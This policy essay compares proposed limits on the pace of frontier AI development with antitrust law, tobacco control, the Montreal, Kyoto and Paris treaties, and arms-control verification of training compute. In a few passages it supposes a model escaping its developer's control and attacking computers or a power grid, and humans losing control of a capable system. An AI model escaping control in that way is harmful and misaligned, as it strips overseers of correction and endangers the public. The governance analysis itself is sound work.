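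Stan explains that the subscribers' complaint uses Amodei's statement that coordinating on pace would require an antitrust waiver, and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Together the statements can sound like a proposal and an acceptance, but Amodei's also suggests that the companies had not yet agreed on a pace, and Altman could have meant that OpenAI would slow down on its own. American courts require evidence of an actual agreement, not just similar behavior, because rivals often respond to the same danger in the same way. The subscribers would also have to show that an agreement had harmed them.

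The lawsuit may discourage developers from discussing safety even if it fails. A formal exemption would remove that risk, but most of the antitrust experts quoted anonymously in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed one. The most common view was that existing law can distinguish real safety cooperation from a disguised cartel, though guidance from regulators would help. Several suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it currently intends to challenge a plan.

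One expert warned that industries have long agreed on anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another thought developers had already shown they could not regulate themselves, and wanted the government to set rules in advance. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request for an exemption "a ruse".

The experts' confidence in existing law seems more convincing for safety research than for pacing. Developers can probably exchange information about a dangerous flaw, or write a common test, without reducing competition much. A federal law already limits antitrust damages for research ventures and standards bodies that register with the government. An agreement to release models later restrains competition more directly. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected a similar safety argument from engineers, who had banned competitive bidding, arguing that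 low prices led to dangerous buildings. The Court held that the rule of reason doesn't allow the defense that competition itself is harmful.

One of the Chamber's experts cited the 1978 case as a reason for caution. A business review letter would not settle the matter either, because the Justice Department uses it to state only its own intentions, and consumers and state attorneys general could still sue. If developers need to agree on a pace, they probably need either a narrow antitrust exemption or a law that sets the pace for them.

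### Has anyone slowed down?

OpenAI gave the clearest example of restraint when it halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on September 28, the day before the accord. Altman said the next day that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model". But OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so the decision delayed its progress by weeks or months at most. The decision also shows that a developer doesn't need an agreement to hold back a model it judges unsafe.

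In November Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the frontier. Anthropic has voluntarily taken first steps toward them and has begun working with embedded evaluators. But Amodei also wrote that month that "everything is happening faster", so the September promises had not yet produced an obvious slowdown. Two months is too short to judge their full effect, because developers had planned their next models and bought the chips for them long before September.

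Amodei also describes a way to restrain rivals without an agreement, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When job candidates choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies become much more interested in the practice. In the two-firm example, attracting researchers and customers through caution raises the payoff for holding back. If they are worth more than 2, the careful company no longer gains by pushing ahead.

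The evidence for this effect comes mainly from Amodei, whose company benefits from a reputation for safety. The effect is also likely to be strongest for measures that job candidates can see and that are easy to adopt, such as publishing a risk report. A company would need to attract a great many more recruits to make up for releasing a leading model six months late.

### Which agreements served the public?

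The record depends mostly on what the companies stopped doing and who could enforce the restraint.

| Restraint | What companies gave up | Who enforced it | Effect on the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tar agreement, 1960 | Advertising lower tar and nicotine | The FTC | Probably harmful, though low tar was a poor measure of safety |
| American carmakers' alleged pact, 1953–1969 | Installing pollution controls early | The carmakers | Harmful |
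| Broadcast ban, 1971 | Television and radio commercials | Federal law | Mixed, since anti-smoking messages disappeared too |
| German carmakers' pact, 2009–2014 | Cleaning exhaust better than the law required | The carmakers | Harmful |
| California car agreement, 2019 | Selling cars that met only weaker federal limits | California | Probably helpful |
| Net-Zero Banking Alliance, 2021–2025 | Some high-emission lending, in principle | Nobody | Probably small |

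The harmful agreements stopped companies from offering something the public needed, such as cleaner exhaust or information about danger. Members also had a financial reason to keep these agreements, since they avoided the cost of improving their products. The California agreement required carmakers to do more, and a regulator that wanted cleaner air could check their cars. The FTC arranged the tar agreement, so government involvement was not enough by itself to prevent a harmful agreement.

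A pact to limit the pace of AI development would restrain a technology that both helps and harms the public. Patients might wait longer for a new drug, while hospitals would have more time to defend their networks against a more capable model. The pact would be justified only if developers used the extra time to make their models safer, which embedded evaluators could check. It should also leave developers free to cut prices, publish safety research and exceed any common standard, because they can do all of these without speeding up development.

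Pitofsky's question from 1998 applies here. Each developer can admit evaluators, report incidents and delay a dangerous model on its own, so none of those steps needs an antitrust exemption. A shared limit on the speed of development does require coordination, but the developers don't have to negotiate it privately. Congress could set the same limit for all of them and fine violators more than they could hope to gain by exceeding it.

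## What made some international restraints hold?

Congress can limit how fast American companies develop AI, but it has no power over developers in China. Governments faced the same problem with tobacco, greenhouse gases and the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, and negotiated treaties on all three.

### Four treaties and their results

The Montreal Protocol protects the ozone layer, which blocks ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer. It covers chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and similar chemicals. CFCs are gases that were once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement both aim to limit global warming.

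| Treaty | Main duties | Membership | Enforcement | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Phase out CFCs and similar chemicals | Every UN member | Ban on trading these chemicals with non-members | CFC production almost ended |
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | Rich countries cut emissions by about 5% on average | Most countries, but not the United States | Larger cuts later for countries that miss their limits | World emissions kept growing |
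| Framework Convention on Tobacco Control, 2003 | Tax tobacco, warn smokers, restrict advertising and indoor smoking | 183 parties, without the United States | Reports, but no penalties | Disputed |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Set a national target, report on it and renew it every five years | Nearly every country, though the United States left in January 2026 | Reports and reviews, but no penalties | Hard to separate from cheaper clean energy |

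The Montreal Protocol achieved the most. *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy* describes how 24 countries agreed to it in 1987 and every UN member eventually joined. Rich countries phased out CFCs by 1995 and the rest of the world by 2010. CFCs trap heat, so the treaty also slowed global warming. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, the economist Scott Barrett (2008) cites an estimate that it had already cut greenhouse gases by four times as much as the Kyoto Protocol was meant to.

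The Kyoto Protocol limited rich countries' emissions from 2008 to 2012 but set no limits for developing countries, including China and India. Canada promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level. By 2005 they were 25% above it, and in 2011 Canada announced that it was leaving. The countries that stayed met their limits, partly because Russia and other former communist countries had spare permits after their heavy industry collapsed. Global carbon dioxide emissions grew by about half between 1990 and 2012.

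Under the Paris Agreement, each country chooses its own target. In 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected about 2.8°C of warming this century under existing policies, compared with 3°C to 3.5°C when countries adopted the agreement. Some of that improvement comes from cheaper solar panels and batteries. Barrett and the economist Astrid Dannenberg tested this kind of promise in a laboratory game. According to Barrett's summary, when players reviewed each other's pledges, they set higher targets and promised more but didn't contribute more.

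The tobacco treaty covers 90% of the world's people, according to PAHO's *Global tobacco control conference concludes with decisions on environment and liability*. Besides taxes and warnings, the treaty requires governments to act against smuggling and to protect health policy from the industry. Only 129 of the 183 parties filed the report they owed in 2025, according to the WHO FCTC Secretariat's *Global progress in implementation of the WHO FCTC* (2025).

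Researchers disagree about whether the tobacco treaty reduced smoking. *Reductions in smoking due to ratification of the Framework Convention* (Paraje, Flores Muñoz and colleagues, 2024) extended earlier smoking trends in 170 countries and compared them with what happened after ratification. Ten years after ratification, there were 15.5% fewer smokers under 25 than the trends predicted, a difference of 24 million people (margin of error 0.4 million to 47.6 million). *Impact of the WHO Framework Convention on Tobacco Control* (Hoffman, Poirier and colleagues, 2019) used a similar method on the number of cigarettes smoked per adult in 71 countries and found that the worldwide decline had not sped up.

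Both studies could be right about the world as a whole, since one counted young smokers and the other counted cigarettes. But their results conflict on which countries improved. Paraje and colleagues found the biggest gains in poor countries, while youth smoking in rich countries fell more slowly than before. Hoffman and colleagues found that people smoked fewer cigarettes than forecast in rich countries and more than forecast in poor and middle-income ones. The treaty's effect is therefore uncertain.

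There is better evidence for the measures the tobacco treaty recommends. In countries that raised tobacco taxes substantially around the time they joined the treaty, the number of young smokers was 28% below trend after ten years, compared with 12% elsewhere. *Global Implementation of Tobacco Demand Reduction Measures* (Hiilamo and Glantz, 2021) also found that countries that had belonged to the treaty for longer were more likely to have smoking bans and picture warnings.

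### Why a country can cut smoking alone

A health minister can justify a cigarette tax whether or not other countries have one, because people who quit smoking benefit either way. The tobacco treaty helps by spreading tested policies and giving ministers support against the industry, and it can do both without penalties.

Cutting carbon dioxide is different, because other countries share the benefit. Imagine ten equal countries. Each country that cuts its emissions loses 5 and gives all ten, including itself, a benefit of 1. If all ten cut, each comes out ahead by 5 (10 − 5). But a country that cuts alone gains 1 and loses 5, so it ends up 4 worse off. If the other nine are already cutting, it gets 9 by not joining them and only 5 by joining. Every country therefore does better by not cutting, whatever the others do, and all ten end up with nothing.

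A treaty can change this only if countries lose something by breaking it or staying outside it. Kyoto's penalty didn't work because a country had to impose it on itself. A country that exceeded its limit by 100 tonnes had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But each country had to agree to its next limit, so it could insist on one that was 130 tonnes looser.

Barrett contrasts this with the World Trade Organization (WTO), which lets the injured country punish the offender. In 2002 the United States put tariffs on imported steel, and the WTO ruled against them. The European Union prepared tariffs on politically sensitive American goods, including Florida oranges, to start a year before a presidential election. President George W. Bush dropped the steel tariffs shortly before the European ones were due to begin.

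### How a trade ban made the Montreal Protocol stable

Members of the Montreal Protocol agreed not to trade CFCs, or products containing them, with countries outside the treaty. Barrett argues that this gave those countries a strong reason to join.

Suppose that members and outsiders in the ten-country example stop trading with each other, and each country loses 1 for every partner it gives up. If seven others have joined, a country that also joins gains 8 from the members' restraint, loses 5 by restraining itself and loses 2 in trade with the two outsiders, so it ends up with 1. If it stays out, it gains 7 from the members' restraint but loses 7 in trade with them, so it ends up with 0.

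| Other countries already in | Result of joining | Result of staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −13 | 0 |
| 6 | −1 | 0 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 9 | 5 | 0 |

A country is therefore better off joining only once seven others have joined. After that, every remaining country wants to join, and once all ten are in, none wants to leave. No trade is lost then, because there are no outsiders left.

*Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2019) gives a general formula for this tipping point. With *N* countries, a net cost of restraint *c* and a trade loss of *t* per partner, joining pays once the number of other members exceeds (*N* − 1)/2 + *c*/(2*t*). Here the net cost is 4, because restraint costs a country 5 and returns 1, and the trade loss is 1 per partner, so the tipping point is 4.5 + 2, or 6.5. If the trade loss were only 0.4 per partner, the tipping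 point would be 9.5. Since there are only nine other countries, joining would never pay, even with the trade ban.

The formula always gives a number greater than half of the other countries, so the first few countries to join take a risk. A treaty can remove that risk by taking effect only when enough countries have ratified it. To take effect, the Montreal Protocol had to be ratified by at least 11 countries that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals it controlled.

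Barrett and Dannenberg tested this idea on groups of five students in Germany. In one version, a single player could link trade to restraint for the whole group. When trade was worth little, all 20 groups tried the link, but fewer than half managed to cooperate. In another version, the link took effect only if four of the five voted for it, and those four then had to hold back. Three-quarters of the 20 groups tried this, and those groups succeeded. Students playing for a few euros are weak evidence of how governments would behave, but the result supports requiring a minimum number of members to join before anyone has to act.

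Members of the Montreal Protocol never had to impose its ban on trade with countries outside the treaty. The threat was believable because the ban would have helped members by stopping CFC production from moving to those countries. The treaty also limited each country's consumption, defined as production plus imports minus exports, so a member couldn't meet its limit by closing its factories and importing the same chemicals.

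Along with the trade ban, funding and extra time for developing countries to comply helped the Montreal Protocol succeed. India at first resisted joining because it planned to expand its CFC industry, as Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* recounts. In 1990 rich countries set up a fund to pay developing countries' compliance costs, and India joined the protocol two years later. By July 2007 the fund had received $2.27 billion.

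According to *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action*, the benefits of protecting the ozone layer also outweighed the costs for most countries, and some influential ones would have gained even by acting alone. In the example, a country that gained 6 instead of 1 from its own restraint wouldn't need a trade ban to persuade it. The ban probably mattered most for countries that had less to gain from acting, or that hoped to sell CFCs to everyone else.

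### Why DuPont changed its position

The American company DuPont was the world's largest CFC producer. After two chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy ozone, DuPont disputed the evidence and helped organize the industry against regulation. It also looked for substitutes, but scaled back the work around 1980. The substitutes would have cost several times as much, and customers had no reason to buy them while CFCs remained legal.

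In 1985 British scientists reported a large hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont announced its support for international limits on CFCs in September 1986, a year before countries agreed on the Montreal Protocol. In March 1988, after an international scientific panel linked CFCs to ozone loss, the company promised to stop making them.

The evidence had become much stronger, and DuPont also might face a strict American law that would not bind its foreign competitors. An international limit would bind them too, and it would create a market for CFC substitutes. Barrett notes that the companies making CFCs were best placed to make these substitutes. CFCs also brought in only about 2% of DuPont's revenue, so the company could afford to stop selling them. It is unclear from the available evidence how much each reason mattered.

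DuPont could sell its customers another refrigerant, but an AI developer that agrees to delay its next model can sell only its current one, which its customers already have.

### Climate clubs and Europe's border charge

In 2015 the economist William Nordhaus proposed using trade to enforce climate policy too. Members of a "climate club" would adopt a common carbon price and put a tariff on all imports from countries outside it. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that in his model, all, some or no countries joined, depending on the tariff and the carbon price.

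Nordhaus assumed that countries outside the club would not retaliate with their own tariffs. Barrett and Dannenberg doubt this, because a country usually gains by retaliating. Retaliation raises the cost of membership and lowers the cost of staying out. A club can still work, but it needs more members before others want to join. If the big trading countries disagree about climate policy, they could end up in a trade war with no cut in emissions.

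The European Union's carbon border charge is more limited. Since January 2026 it has applied to imports of steel, cement, aluminum, fertilizer, hydrogen and electricity. Suppose a factory abroad emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide to make a tonne of steel, and a European permit to emit one tonne costs €75. The full charge is €150, minus any carbon price already paid at home. The exporting country's government can collect the €150 itself by charging its own factories the same price. The actual charge starts much lower because European factories still get many of their permits free, but it will rise as the EU phases those out by 2034.

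The border charge reduces leakage, since a steelmaker gains less by moving to a country without a carbon price. It does little about the coal that such a country burns to heat its own homes. Barrett warned in 2008 that border charges would leave the free-riding problem in place. They are also difficult to calculate, because making two identical steel beams can produce very different emissions. The Montreal Protocol's negotiators had the same difficulty when they considered extending a ban on products containing CFCs to products made with them, which experts concluded was impractical.

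A border charge on goods made with an unapproved AI model would be even harder to apply, because a customs officer can test a refrigerator for CFCs but can't tell which model its designers used.

### Which pattern does frontier AI fit?

Some AI policy resembles tobacco control. A country that protects children from manipulative chatbots gets most of the benefit itself, so it doesn't need a treaty to begin.

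Catastrophic risks are closer to the carbon problem. A model that escapes its developer's control can attack computers anywhere, so a country that bears the burden of caution shares the benefit with the whole world. Rivalry makes cooperation harder still, because a country with much better AI than its neighbor might become able to dominate it, which burning more coal wouldn't allow.

AI should be easier to restrain than carbon in one respect, because only the United States and China have several companies at or near the frontier. Barrett and Dannenberg explain that trade agreements are easier to enforce than climate agreements because trade is bilateral, so each country can punish the other directly. The United States and China could enforce an AI pact in the same way, since each could resume development if the other did. That threat would work only if each could detect the other's violation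 before it produced a decisive lead.

The research group Epoch AI estimated early in 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by about seven months on average since 2023. Many Chinese developers also publish their models' weights. A pact that bound only American companies would therefore leave freely available Chinese models not much weaker than the American ones it had stopped. Even a pact that included China would need rules on publishing weights, because nobody can stop a downloaded file at the border as customs officers can stop a shipment of CFCs.

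Advanced chips are the closest AI equivalent to the goods covered by the Montreal Protocol's trade ban. Members of an AI treaty could agree to sell them only to each other. A country outside the treaty would struggle to replace them, since even China's chipmakers produce fewer and less powerful chips.

American export controls may slow Chinese AI, but they currently give Beijing no reason to restrain its developers. Countries outside the Montreal Protocol could regain their trade by joining, whereas China can't get the restricted chips by agreeing to restraints. The United States tightened the controls again just before President Trump met President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The new rule requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that supply significant computing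 power to Chinese companies, the law firm Morrison Foerster explained in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

Washington could offer China chips in return for restraint, but China would keep the chips if the agreement collapsed. A treaty could reduce this danger by requiring that the chips be released gradually or placed in data centers that both sides can inspect.

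Other countries might join for money, as India joined the Montreal Protocol. Christoph suggests that governments auction permits for large training runs and spend some of the revenue on AI infrastructure and auditors in poorer countries. This would resemble the Protocol's fund, although few poorer countries could train a frontier model. These countries would matter more as places where a developer might build a data center to escape the rules.

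### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

During Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the US and China agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, found that the Chinese statement gave few details and that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) reports that the White House called the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" because Trump dislikes the term AI, while China called them an AI dialogue.

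In Shenzhen on November 19, Trump and Xi agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety, BigGo Finance reported. They also discussed superintelligence without defining it in detail. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

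Trump nevertheless opposed global rules on AI at the same summit, while Xi asked for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the dispute over chips also remained open. Xi's request may be sincere, but a country that is behind in AI would also benefit if the leading country slowed down.

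The American and Chinese governments have not announced any limit on how fast they develop AI. A channel for communicating about AI incidents could still prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, for instance if an escaped American model attacked a Chinese power grid and Beijing took it for an act of war. Talks that set no limits have also led to stronger agreements before. In 1985 countries signed a convention on the ozone layer that required no cuts, and the Montreal Protocol followed two years later. But the 1992 climate convention required no cuts either, and it led to the Kyoto Protocol, which was much less effective than Montreal.

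### How could inspectors check an AI agreement?

Scientists could check compliance with the Montreal Protocol by sampling the air. In 2018 they reported that the level of one CFC in the atmosphere was falling more slowly than it should have been, and they later traced much of the unexpected emissions to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply. Air sampling can't detect an AI training run, so inspectors would have to look for the computers.

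*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) examines three tasks inspectors would have to perform: locating the computers used for AI, confirming that known computers are not being used for a large training run, and checking that safety test results are genuine. It uses limits on training computation as a stand-in for danger because researchers can't yet agree on what would prove a model safe.

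Large data centers are hard to hide. The 32,000 chips needed for a three-month run of 10²⁶ operations draw roughly 45 megawatts of electricity. Inspectors can find such data centers using satellite images of the buildings and cooling equipment, or records of chip sales. If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, 900 chips could match that run two years later. They would use little more than one megawatt, about as much as a large office building.

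Inspectors can find a data center without learning what its chips are doing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes that a government account for all of its large-scale AI computation, as a company accounts for its money. Inspectors would compare the activities the government declares with the number of chips it has. They could combine six methods, including security features built into chips, monitoring devices attached to them and protection for whistleblowers. If one method failed, another might still reveal a violation. But engineers have yet to build or thoroughly test much of the equipment.

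Even a small gap in the accounts could eventually hide a training run. A site with 100,000 chips provides 216 million chip-hours in 90 days. If inspectors can account for 98% of them, about 4.3 million are missing. Training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes about 69 million chip-hours, so the gap is far too small to hide that today. But at the same rate of improvement, developers could match that model two years later with 1.9 million chip-hours, which would fit within the gap. Inspectors would need to become more accurate every year to keep detecting models of the same ability.

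A government could also describe a training run as ordinary use by customers, or split it among several sites. Its researchers could keep improving algorithms with few chips and copy a finished model onto a handful of drives. Inspectors are much more likely to miss these activities than a new data center.

An inspector who can see exactly what a chip is computing could steal a company's methods or learn about the host country's military work. Designers therefore want devices that confirm a rule is being followed without revealing anything else. Both countries would have to trust the device, including the one that didn't build it.

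Two arms control agreements from 1972 show why verification matters. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their long-range missiles while remaining enemies, and satellites let each side count the other's launchers. That same year, countries agreed to ban biological weapons, but the treaty had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran a huge biological weapons program.

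### Is restraint unilateral disarmament?

People who see AI mainly as a contest with China argue that a country that slows down is disarming itself. If China continued, it might gain better cyberweapons, faster military planning and control of the world's most valuable industry. An agreement wouldn't help if China could cheat in secret. And because AI is used to build better AI, the country that waited might never catch up.

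The reply is that a race could also destroy the winner. If two countries faced the payoffs from the two-firm example, each would get 6 if both held back and 4 if both raced. A country that raced alone would get 8 and leave the other with 2. Both would race, because each would do better by racing whatever the other did.

Suppose also that an AI catastrophe would mean a loss of 30 for each country. If only one country races, the chance of a catastrophe is 10%, so each country's expected loss is 3. If both race, the chance rises only to 12% and the expected loss to 3.6, because the first racer has already created most of the danger.

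| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 6 | −1 |
| **Race** | 5 | 0.4 |

A country now does best to hold back if its rival does, though racing is still its best response to a rival that races. The warning about unilateral disarmament therefore applies to a country that stops alone, but not to two countries that stop together and can check on each other, because checking gives each the confidence to hold back.

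The result depends on how large each government thinks the danger is. If a government believes that racing alone carries a 5% chance of catastrophe, the expected loss is only 1.5. Racing against a cautious rival is then worth 6.5, compared with 6 for staying cautious, and the agreement fails. This happens whenever a government puts the chance below about 6.7%. Two governments with the same interests can therefore fail to agree because one of them thinks the danger is smaller.

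A clearly visible danger makes agreement easier. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports an experiment in which groups had to contribute enough money to avoid a simulated catastrophe. Even with an early warning, groups tended to contribute too little to be certain of avoiding it. Together with Barrett and Dannenberg's earlier results, the experiment suggests that people cooperate to stay clear of a threshold if they know where it is. They may need to know its position to within 10–30%. Nobody can estimate with that precision how capable an AI model must be before humans lose control of it, so the US and Chinese governments could both fear that threshold and still each try to get a little closer to it than the other.

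## Where does the comparison break down?

A cigarette sold in 1990 harmed its smoker in much the same way as one sold in 1950, and researchers could count the victims. Frontier AI changes every few months, is far more useful than cigarettes, and may do its worst damage in ways nobody has yet observed.

### What makes AI harder or easier to restrain?

AI's wide benefits make it harder to restrain than tobacco. Smokers who quit lose little of value, so a government that cuts smoking doesn't have to weigh lost cures against the lives it saves. Suppose the next generation of AI models would lead to a drug that saves 20,000 lives a year. A rule that delayed the drug by six months would cause about 10,000 deaths. With eight billion people alive, the delay would still prevent more deaths than it caused, on average, if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than one in 800,000. But nobody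 can measure a chance that small. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, whom Casper and colleagues quote, think estimates of the probability of such a catastrophe are meaningless because there are no past cases to check them against.

Fossil fuels are harder to give up than today's AI. They supply 84% of the world's energy, according to Harrison's *Efficacy of AI Activism*, a survey of past campaigns against technologies. A country that stopped using today's AI would still have heat and light, though AI becomes harder to give up as more businesses come to depend on it.

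Some of AI's harms are only forecast, so opponents of regulation can ask for proof that doesn't exist yet. Several members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of mass casualties from advanced models. Casper and colleagues respond by citing the space shuttle Challenger, which flew nine successful missions before it broke up in 1986. Even if every flight had a 5% chance of disaster, there would be a 63% chance of nine successes in a row (0.95⁹), so a short record without accidents is weak evidence of safety.

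Governments have sometimes acted on a forecast of harm. The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in the late 1970s, years before anyone found the ozone hole. But CFCs in spray cans, unlike more capable AI models, had cheap substitutes. AI developers' own warnings may make it easier to persuade legislators to act before a disaster.

Military demand also makes AI harder to restrain. Armies need oil, but a government can tax drivers without restricting military fuel. The same AI model may serve office workers and military planners, so limiting it for one group would limit it for the other. Some countries have still given up weapons they wanted. Sweden was able to build nuclear weapons by the late 1950s and formally abandoned the program in 1968. The weapons were expensive and unpopular, and a small arsenal might only have drawn the country into a war. Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons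 on its territory by 1995, with American money and technical help. But neither country was giving up a lead over its main rival, as the United States would be if it alone slowed AI development.

The clearest reason AI is easier to restrain than carbon dioxide is that it has few developers and a concentrated supply of chips, but this advantage lasts only while strong models need enormous amounts of computation. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026) gives the example of R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. Training R1 took an estimated 3 × 10²⁴ operations, 3% of SB 1047's threshold, and reportedly cost $6.3 million. Yet R1 scored higher on one general benchmark than leading models from a few months earlier.

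DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model, so nobody can recall it. Regulation is much less effective once a model's weights are public. When refiners stopped adding lead to gasoline, children's blood lead levels soon fell, but a downloaded model can stay in use whatever its developer does next, much as carbon dioxide stays in the air after it is emitted. Governments therefore have to restrict a dangerous model before its weights become public. The damage is somewhat limited because old models fall behind newer ones and people can also use them to defend their networks.

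Finally, a large enough catastrophe might allow no correction. About 185,000 people have died in civil aviation accidents, according to Higgins in *Flying Is Safe Thanks to Data and Cooperation*, and the industry became safe by learning from those accidents. If humans lost control of a much more capable AI system, they might not be able to write better rules afterward or sue the developer, which could not pay for the damage in any case. This strengthens the case for acting early but also makes it harder, because voters usually demand safety rules after a disaster.

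Nuclear regulators make a plant's owner show in advance that the risk is below a set limit. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* describes a proposal to apply this principle, called affirmative safety, to AI developers. But engineers can estimate how often a reactor's pumps and valves fail, and nobody has comparable figures for an AI model's behavior.

### How much would AI change while a government wrote a rule?

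METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months on tasks that are mostly about software.

The best public models can now complete tasks of up to 27 hours. If that length kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double about 6.7 times during a two-year rulemaking (24 ÷ 3.6), growing about a hundredfold (2 to the power 6.7). Models would then be completing tasks of about 2,700 hours, or roughly 16 months of full-time work, by the time the rule took effect.

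Lawsuits would add to the delay. The EPA waited 27 months for the courts to uphold its 1973 limits on lead in gasoline. The same trend would produce a 180-fold increase in that time. The EPA's limits still suited the product after the wait, because the lead compound in gasoline was the same in 1976 as in 1923.

The growth rate seems fairly solid. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed the data to allow for errors in the human completion times, and the doubling time never changed by more than 10%. A 10% change either way would mean an increase of between 67-fold and 170-fold over two years. The task lengths are less certain and could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR's harder tasks had more skilled human testers, which ErnestScribbler could not check.

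A bigger doubt is whether the tests resemble real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated tasks were 33 times as long as those AI could do at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. If AI improved as fast at real work as on the tests, a gap of that size would put real work only 18 or 19 months behind, since 33 is about five doublings. But Naam also finds that task lengths inside OpenAI grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolated ones.

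Progress may also be narrower than the trend suggests. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers, which makes it easier to train models. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

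On the other hand, AI may speed up its own development. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes METR's study of Anthropic. METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and thought AI's help with research probably caused most of the speedup.

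A model that can complete tasks a hundred times longer isn't necessarily a hundred times more dangerous. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure shows how much more capable one model is than another in the way a thermometer shows how much hotter one day is than the next. If a cyberattack takes a skilled person 20 hours, the danger rises sharply when models can complete 20-hour tasks and may rise little after that.

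Even a tenth of the predicted growth would make many of a rule's technical details obsolete before it took effect. Legislators can partly avoid this by writing duties that don't depend on a particular ability, such as testing every new model before internal use, and by letting a regulator update the tests. The cigarette warning of 1966 was still accurate 16 years after the main studies, but an AI rule delayed that long would be out of date.

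### Are tobacco and oil fair examples?

People study tobacco and oil because both turned out to be very harmful. Casper and colleagues also cite acid rain and the ozone layer as cases where industry called for more evidence to delay regulation, and those harms were real too. Anyone who looks only at such cases will conclude that governments should have acted sooner.

A legislator facing a new technology doesn't yet know whether it will prove as harmful as tobacco or fossil fuels. Suppose 100 technologies cause alarm, of which 20 prove very harmful and 80 harmless. If society gains 10 from regulating each harmful technology early and loses 2 from regulating each harmless one, regulating all 100 early brings a net gain of 40 (200 − 160). If it loses 3 for each harmless one instead, the result is a net loss of 40 (200 − 240). Someone who studied only the 20 harmful technologies would recommend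 early regulation in both cases.

Rules that did more harm than good are therefore just as relevant. The best-known example is Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865, known as the Red Flag Act. It required a crew of three for every self-propelled road vehicle, including one person who walked at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. It also limited vehicles to 4 miles an hour on open roads and 2 in towns.

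Lindsey explains that Parliament was responding to real accidents. Steam engines weighing up to 14 tons had killed people on narrow roads, and they frightened horses. Railway companies and carriage operators also lobbied for strict limits on their new competitors. By the late 1880s, German engineers were building much lighter cars with internal combustion engines, but the law treated a one-ton car like a 14-ton engine. Parliament finally dropped the walking escort in 1896 and raised the speed limit to 14 miles an hour.

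Critics say the act made Britain lose its early lead in cars. Lindsey doesn't try to prove this, and the dates suggest a smaller effect, because the new cars existed for only about the last ten of the act's 31 years. The act's clearest fault was that Parliament set the speed limits in law and did not change them when vehicles improved. A fixed compute threshold could become outdated in the same way.

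Lindsey also describes early laws that did too little. Congress passed a steamboat safety law in 1838, then passed others in 1852 and 1871 because the earlier ones had failed to prevent disasters. Under the Pure Food and Drug Act of 1906, manufacturers had to list a medicine's ingredients truthfully but could still claim that it cured cancer. They could sell a new drug without first showing that it was safe until 1938, when the law changed after a poisonous medicine had killed about 100 people.

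Nuclear power is a more disputed example. Ellis (2015), in *Self-Regulation in the US Commercial Nuclear Power Industry*, counts 237 reactors that American utilities ordered between 1965 and 1978, and 97 cancellations. Critics blame regulation, but construction costs were rising and electricity demand was growing more slowly than utilities had expected. Germany made a clearer political choice. After the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan, it decided to close its reactors, and it shut the last one in April 2023 despite an energy crisis.

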